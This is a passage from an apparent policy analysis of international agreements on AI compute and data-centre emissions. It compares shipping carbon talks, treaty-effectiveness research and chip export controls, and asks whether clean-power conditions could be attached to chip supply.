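The framework set two limits on the greenhouse gases a large ship could emit per unit of fuel energy. In 2028 the stricter limit would be 17% below the 2008 average and the looser one 4% below. A ship would pay $100 a tonne for emissions between the two limits and $380 a tonne for emissions above the looser one. A ship emitting at the 2008 average would pay about $105 for each tonne of fuel oil it burned, about a fifth of the fuel's price if it cost $500 a tonne. The money would go into a fund to reward clean ships and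 help poorer countries.

Shipping rules are difficult to escape because IMO conventions let members inspect any foreign ship that enters their ports, and members apply the same rules to ships from non-member countries. In practice they inspect only some ships, chosen largely by risk. The framework also needed only a two-thirds majority to pass. A country that disliked it could not stay out, as the United States had stayed out of Kyoto, so it had to stop the others from adopting it.

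In October 2025, before the vote to adopt the International Maritime Organization's Net-Zero Framework, the United States threatened the framework's supporters with tariffs, port fees and visa restrictions. Saudi Arabia then proposed delaying the vote by a year, and the proposal passed by 57 votes to 49. China had supported the framework in April but voted for the delay.

The IMO Net-Zero Framework seemed to be recovering in 2026. In September it came through another round of talks largely intact (Schuler, *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks*, 2026). Governments met in London from 30 November to try to adopt it. China, Brazil, the EU and small island states backed it, but strong opposition, mostly from oil producers, blocked it again (Carbon Brief, *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations*, 2026). The United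 States instead proposed a voluntary reward scheme that would count liquefied natural gas as an alternative fuel (MarineLink, *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price*, 2026).

The talks ended on 4 December without a vote. *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026) reports that the IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, thought forcing a decision would make later work on guidelines and certification harder. Most countries still supported the core design, according to the World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026). But that majority may not have reached two-thirds, and a failed vote might have ended the framework.

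Members instead approved the outline of a weaker package, which they will negotiate in April 2027. It starts with a single limit that splits into two at an unspecified date. Carbon Brief reports that ships could also comply by investing in clean shipping projects and keeping the returns, so a company might profit from missing its target. The rules would take effect in 2029 at the earliest, with compliance from 2030. Tonga warned that the text only postpones the main arguments to the next session.

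The shipping talks suggest that majority voting would help a data-centre agreement less than its supporters hope. Supporters sometimes blame the consensus rule for weak results at climate conferences, but in the shipping talks the United States could punish countries for voting yes. Many of those countries backed down, even though they had more at stake in shipping than they have in data centres.

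### Whether treaties work in general

It is easy to pick individual cases that suit an argument. The broadest attempt to avoid this is *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* by Steven Hoffman and colleagues (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2022). According to Hoffman's account for Democracy Without Borders, the team worked for ten years, searching 11 databases and going through 24,096 records to find 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects.

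The studies measured outcomes as different as emissions and child labour, so the researchers converted each result into a common score, the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of uncertainty). A treaty that cut emissions by an estimated 4%, with a standard error of 2%, would score 2. They then averaged the scores by subject and by type of treaty.

Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that only trade and finance treaties consistently did what their members intended. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, shipping and security had no measurable effect on average. Outside trade and finance, the only design feature linked to better results was enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Provisions for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. Treaties negotiated in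 smaller forums also tended to do better.

This is bad news for people who hope disclosure alone will change what governments do, but the method has serious limits. Mathieu Poirier, one of the researchers, acknowledges in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that only about 82 of the 224 studies gave enough detail to combine. The common score is also a poor measure of an effect's size, because a tiny effect in a very large study can score higher than a big one in a small study. Averages also hide exceptions, notably the Montreal Protocol.

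The finding on enforcement is the hardest to interpret because governments accept penalties when they expect to comply and want to make sure others do, as with ozone. If enforcement mostly appears in treaties that were going to succeed anyway, adding fines to an unpopular agreement would only drive members away. Koubi and colleagues found that enforcement didn't reduce participation in their sample, which is somewhat reassuring, but the treaties they studied were self-selected in the same way.

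Poirier and Hoffman also report larger effects just after countries sign a treaty than after it becomes law. They suggest that negotiation itself changes what governments consider normal. If so, even a weak text like the Antalya AI Pledge might do some good, though mainly among the governments that took part.

### How AI compute compares

| | Ozone chemicals | Fossil fuels (Kyoto, Paris) | Aviation and shipping | AI compute |
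|---|---|---|---|---|
| Producers | A few chemical companies | Dozens of countries | Hundreds of airlines, tens of thousands of ships | A few chip companies |
| Substitutes | Available within years | Increasingly cheap | Scarce and expensive fuels | Clean power for gas, but nothing for the chips |
| Cost of restraint | Very low | High in 1997, lower now | Low for offsets, moderate for clean fuel | Low for clean power, very high for a compute limit |
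| Visibility | Sales records and air samples | Fuel records | Fuel records and port inspections | Large sites visible, small clusters and workloads mostly hidden |
| Side payments | Fund for developing countries | Spare allowances and climate finance | Credit purchases and a proposed fund | Access to chips or models, so far only proposed |

Of the cases in the table, ozone chemicals look most like AI compute in their number of producers. TSMC's share of advanced AI chips is much larger than DuPont's share of CFCs ever was. But DuPont could sell a replacement for CFCs, whereas Nvidia has no substitute for computing to sell, so a limit on chips would shrink its market.

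Unlike a compute limit, a clean-power rule has a substitute for what it restricts, but each country would gain far less than it did from protecting the ozone layer. American data centres emit about 80 million tonnes of CO2 a year. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 2023 that each tonne does about $190 of damage, so these emissions do about $15 billion of damage worldwide each year. If 15% of that damage falls on the United States, it would gain about $2.3 billion a year by eliminating them. Replacing the fossil share of the data centres' power at an extra 2 cents per kilowatt-hour would cost about $2.7 billion a year. The United States would roughly break even, whereas its return on giving up CFCs by itself was 65 to 1. The world would gain more than five times the cost, and Barrett thought countries most need outside incentives to join agreements on this kind of problem.

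Rules for oil tankers suggest that compliance can depend on whether violations are visible. In the 1970s governments limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea when cleaning its tanks, and crews widely ignored the limits because nobody could see the discharges. Governments then required new tankers to carry separate tanks for ballast water. The political scientist Ronald Mitchell found in 1994 that nearly all owners complied with this much more expensive rule, because inspectors in port could see whether a ship had the tanks. Inspectors could similarly check how many chips a site holds, or whether it has a clean-power contract and a meter. A ban on certain training runs would be harder to check, as the discharge limits were.

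Side payments would be awkward in a compute agreement because they would have to go mainly to the richest country. The Montreal Protocol's fund paid poor countries that might otherwise have expanded production of ozone-depleting chemicals. Developing countries have little AI compute to give up, so a few billion dollars, or access to chips, might well persuade them to accept clean-power rules. But the United States holds most of the compute, and nobody could pay it enough to give up its lead.

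The ozone analogy is weakest on military power. Armed forces used some ozone-destroying chemicals, chiefly halons for putting out fires in aircraft and tanks, and the protocol let them keep using recycled stocks, but no government thought halons would decide a war. The United States and China both think AI might, so each would judge a compute limit partly by how it affected the other. In Barrett's model, a country's gain depends only on its own costs and benefits. If each government also counts its rival's loss as its own gain, a limit that benefits both countries equally may no longer appeal to either.

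Trade restrictions would also work differently in a data-centre agreement than in the Montreal Protocol. The Protocol's first members included the main producers and the richest markets, so countries outside it lost access to goods they needed. A data-centre agreement without the United States would lack the largest holder of AI compute and the designers of most AI chips. Its members would depend on American companies for the chips they were trying to regulate.

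## What export controls show about governing chips

The countries that make AI chips can refuse to sell them, a power that members of most treaties lack. Members of a supplier regime, such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, usually tell each other when they refuse an export licence, so that a buyer turned down in one country can't place the same order in another. Each refusal also tempts other members to sell, because the buyer will then pay more.

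Members of a supplier regime give up some sales but can use as much of the technology at home as they like. This makes the regime much easier to agree on than shared limits on use. It is also a poor way to limit a technology that its own members use most, because export licences don't restrict domestic uses such as a gas-powered data centre in Texas.

### CoCom and the Wassenaar Arrangement

The United States and its Western European allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, in 1949 to keep military and advanced civilian technology from the Soviet bloc. They soon extended the controls to China. CoCom had no treaty and only a small office in Paris, but any member could veto another's request to sell a listed item.

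CoCom members often disagreed about how much to block. In 1957 Britain dropped the stricter rules for China over American objections. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway secretly sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled equipment for milling quieter submarine propellers. CoCom learned of the sales only when an employee of a trading company involved in the deal reported them. The controls probably slowed Soviet computing, which relied heavily on copies of IBM machines and stayed years behind, but central planning would have held it back anyway.

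CoCom closed in 1994, and the Wassenaar Arrangement succeeded it in 1996. It has 42 members, including Russia but not China. Members agree on a control list by consensus, but each country decides its own export licences and none can veto another's sale. Since invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia has used the consensus rule to block many additions to the list. In 2024 the United States, Japan and several European members responded outside the arrangement by adopting similar national controls on quantum computers and advanced chipmaking equipment. A supplier group for AI chips would also have to choose between including a rival and being able to act against it.

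### Nuclear supply and the offer of access

Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return, they would get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers would negotiate towards disarmament. Suppliers would sell a reactor only to a country that let international inspectors account for its uranium.

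Inspection conditions on nuclear exports were weak while suppliers applied different versions of them. A 1978 American law required buyers to open all their nuclear sites to inspection, but India refused. France then took over the supply of fuel for India's Tarapur reactors, and India kept its other sites closed. The Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted the stricter condition only in 1992, and it exempted India in 2008 at American urging. Pakistan built a bomb partly with components its agents bought from European companies. Nuclear supply controls seem to have delayed determined governments without stopping them. The offer of access to nuclear supplies probably mattered more to the many undecided countries.

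### American chip controls since 2022

In October 2022 the United States began requiring licences to sell China the most powerful AI chips and the machines for making advanced chips. It also claims authority over chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so the rules cover TSMC's production in Taiwan. It has changed the limits often since then.

| Date | Change in American rules | What followed |
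|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for chips above set limits on speed and connections | Nvidia sold China versions with slower connections |
| October 2023 | Tighter limits that covered those versions | Nvidia designed the much slower H20 |
| January 2025 | Diffusion rule, with caps for most countries | The government dropped it in May |
| April 2025 | Licences for the H20 | Sales allowed again that summer, for a 15% share of revenue |
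| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the faster H200 | Beijing restricted imports |
| November 2026 | Licences for foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies | China threatened countermeasures |

The United States needed Dutch and Japanese cooperation to restrict China's access to chipmaking machines, because companies in those countries could have sold China much of what American companies were not allowed to sell. The Netherlands had withheld ASML's most advanced lithography machines from China since 2019. Both countries agreed to wider controls in early 2023, and their rules took effect that summer and autumn. Chinese chipmakers used the delay and the remaining gaps in the controls to stockpile machines, and China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from about 14% in 2022 to about 40% in 2024.

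The diffusion rule came closest to rationing compute worldwide. Eighteen allies could have bought chips freely, while most other countries would each have had a cap of roughly 50,000 H100s over about three years, with exceptions for trusted companies. Large American cloud companies would have had to keep at least half their AI computing power in the United States to get the most flexible licence. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the Trump administration abandoned the rule amid protests from industry and American allies. If friendly governments objected to a cap meant to keep chips from China, they would probably object to a climate-based cap too.

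The licensed H200 sales show that the buyer's government can also restrict trade. In July 2026 an American official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). China began admitting the chips case by case in August, but *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that companies had to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped shipping them without saying why (AsiaOne, 2026, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*).

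### The controls in December 2026

Chinese companies had been able to rent restricted chips in other countries. The newest American rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), covers what data centres do with their chips. Since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence if they know that a foreign data centre will supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres already doing this have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that shops and social media run.

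"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores 989 × 16, or about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Including cooling, these would draw around 1 megawatt, and at 40% utilisation they would take about a year to perform 10^25 FLOP. Linked data centres are counted together, so an operator can't avoid the rule by splitting the work among them.

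Exporters also need licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion to China. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. The bureau threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and other penalties.

Chip-location checks are not yet compulsory. The proposed Chip Security Act would let the US government choose among inspections, company statements and signals from the chips. A chip could reply to a server at a known place, and a quick reply would prove that the chip is nearby, because light in optical fibre takes about a millisecond to travel 100 kilometres and back. An industry association called such requirements "potentially infeasible", but Nvidia's representatives privately told a congressman who supports the bill that the company could meet them,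 according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March would give the government up to a year to require the checks. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill mentions only "periodic" audits, which would let an owner move chips before inspectors arrived. Congress is considering including the bill in its annual defence package. On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee backed adding a group of chip bills to the package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

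China has its own supply controls. It refines most of the world's rare earths and produces nearly all its gallium, a metal used in some semiconductors. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reports that the ban is suspended until 27 January 2027, but Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) notes that sales to American military users are still banned. China's April 2025 rare-earth controls also remain, but its much broader October 2025 controls are suspended until 10 January, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The October controls would have covered some foreign products in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1%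 of the value, much as American rules cover chips made in Taiwan.

### How much compute China has

Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million leading AI chips, of which 1.12 million, or under 6%, belong to China. China had 15% of the compute in Epoch AI's May 2025 tally of known clusters, but its share may not have fallen, because one figure measures chips and the other measures compute in known clusters. Neither figure is likely to include all the smuggled chips or the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

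Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have brought into China. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that they brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, most likely about 140,000. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), published by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on chips, gives a much higher figure. It reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China, which would be between 750,000 and 1.1 million chips at 1.4 to 2 kilowatts each.

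Part of Nanos and colleagues' evidence is public. China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports sending it. China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it shipped them, so a server that goes through Malaysia appears only in China's figures. Many of these machines are ordinary servers, but those arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, a typical price for a server with eight advanced AI chips. Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of such trade in 2026. At $400,000 a server, that would be about 220,000 chips, which would need 300 to 440 megawatts of power. The rest of their estimate depends on private data.

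Even if the count of 1.12 million missed every smuggled chip and SemiAnalysis's estimate of their number is right, China would have only about 10% of the world's leading AI chips. But smuggling is still large enough to matter. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators in December, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips".

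China's own factories have not filled the gap. An American official estimated in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, while Nvidia was selling millions. Chinese output has presumably grown since then. Chinese chipmakers can't buy ASML's best lithography machines and have trouble getting enough fast memory. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype of such a machine but had not yet made working chips with it.

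### Whether the controls worked

Supporters of the controls can point to that shortage. Without the controls, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance would probably have bought as many of Nvidia's best chips as American companies did. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

The controls have had less effect on Chinese models. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 chips that Nvidia had designed with slower connections to comply with the 2022 rules.

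A developer can have much less compute than its rivals and still build models that are nearly as good. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a developer that uses the newest methods to reach that capability seven months after a rival needs only about a third as much as the rival did. Chip controls therefore limit how many copies of a model China can run, and how many experiments its researchers can try, more than they limit how good its best model is.

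Critics think the controls created a protected market for Nvidia's rivals. Castellano (2026) argues in *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors* that the controls may give Huawei and the chip designer Cambricon something that subsidies never could. James finds that Chinese chips have taken over the domestic market. But a company can dominate a market that is short of chips without supplying much computing power. China had made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal by 2015, years before the controls.

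Beijing's treatment of the H200 is better evidence for the critics. AsiaOne cites a Reuters report that 600,000 of the chips were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales of $2.4 billion, which would mean $4,000 a chip, because an H200 sells for around $30,000. But even if the true number is much smaller, Beijing is short of compute and is still turning away chips faster than China's own to build up the domestic industry. The controls have probably worked in the short run while making China's chip industry stronger in the long run, and relaxing them now may not undo that.

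### Supplying chips only to clean sites

The same suppliers could try to enforce a climate-aligned agreement. An operator that wanted AI chips would first register its site and show that the site had a meter and enough new clean power. Once the chips were shipped, the operator would report its electricity use and power sources every year. Suppliers would send no more chips to an operator that broke the rules.

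The American rule of November 2026 already requires exporters to find out who a data centre's customers are, and it continues to apply if those customers change after the sale. Its purpose isn't climate policy, but the same licence form could include questions about power. The rule's threshold of roughly 1 megawatt is low enough to include most sites that matter for the climate.

The threat would be strong. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a three-month delay costs a 100-megawatt American site $178 million over its life, about as much as seven years of the €80 carbon price in the earlier example. Complying would cost much less. If clean power were 2 cents a kilowatt-hour more expensive, the site would pay an extra $14 million a year, under 2% of its annual costs. Smuggling should also be a smaller problem than it is with China, because an operator could get chips legally by paying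 this extra cost, while a Chinese company often can't get them legally.

But clean power can take longer to get than gas, and a six-month wait would cost the same site $353 million. Governments could offset some of that cost by approving clean sites faster, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues recommend for other reasons. Faster approval, like the nuclear bargain, would give buyers something in return for accepting the conditions.

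Several governments would have to agree, and they control different things.

| Government | What it controls | Main cost of taking part |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Most chip designs, and exports of chips made with American technology | Binding clean-power rules at home |
| Taiwan | TSMC's factories | A quarrel with its military protector, if it acted without the United States |
| South Korea | Most of the fast memory | Sales lost to the American company Micron, if it acted alone |
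| Netherlands and Japan | Chipmaking machines | Sales lost if they cut off a factory |
| China | Huawei's chips and many critical minerals | Reports on its data centres to its rivals |

An agreement would not work without the United States, which would have to do more than license exports. About three-quarters of AI compute is on American soil, so a condition that applied only to exports would require data centres in Kenya or Brazil to prove that their power was clean, while those in Virginia could run on gas. Applying the condition at home would require a domestic law, which the Trump administration would oppose. The other suppliers could refuse to make chips for American sites without clean power, but they depend on American technology, most also depend on American protection, and the United States could retaliate as it did over shipping. ASML has the least control over individual sites,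 since its machines make chips for thousands of customers.

Chip companies could not easily do this by themselves either. An agreement among competitors to refuse certain customers might break competition law, and each would worry about losing sales to the others. A 100-megawatt site needs about 50,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, an order worth well over a billion dollars. While chips are scarce, Nvidia could sell them to another buyer, but once supply catches up, every refusal would mean a lost sale. Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told the Senate that the United States is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology, and that "no company alone can stop smuggling". A company with those views is unlikely to turn customers away voluntarily because of their power supply.

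Withholding chips also works only before a sale. Chips last for about five years, so an operator that planned to build once could comply until delivery and then switch to gas power. The big cloud companies buy new chips every year, so losing access would hurt them much more. They also own most of the world's AI compute, so the scheme would work best on the operators with the most compute.

### Rivalry and trust

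China could undermine such a scheme by selling Huawei's chips without conditions, as France undermined the American conditions on India's nuclear fuel. China has few chips to spare for now, so the suppliers have considerable leverage, but that leverage will shrink as Chinese production grows.

China would also have reason to see the scheme as another American control presented as climate policy. Its foreign ministry called the November rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), and its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). In July 2025, after American lawmakers proposed location checks for chips, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 chip had a hidden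 way to track it or shut it down, which Nvidia denied. China is less likely to accept such features as neutral instruments in a treaty if the United States uses them to enforce its export controls.

The controls could also help an agreement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that concentrating compute through export controls reduces the number of governments that must take part in verification. The United States could also offer to relax the controls if China accepts limits or inspections. That offer would be worth less to China now than in 2022, because China now restricts purchases of some chips that the United States allows it to buy.

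The two governments have made deals despite their rivalry. A week after denouncing the November rule, China extended its suspension of the gallium ban. But the extension was for only two months, and a data centre owner choosing between a gas plant and a wind farm needs to know the rules for the next twenty years.
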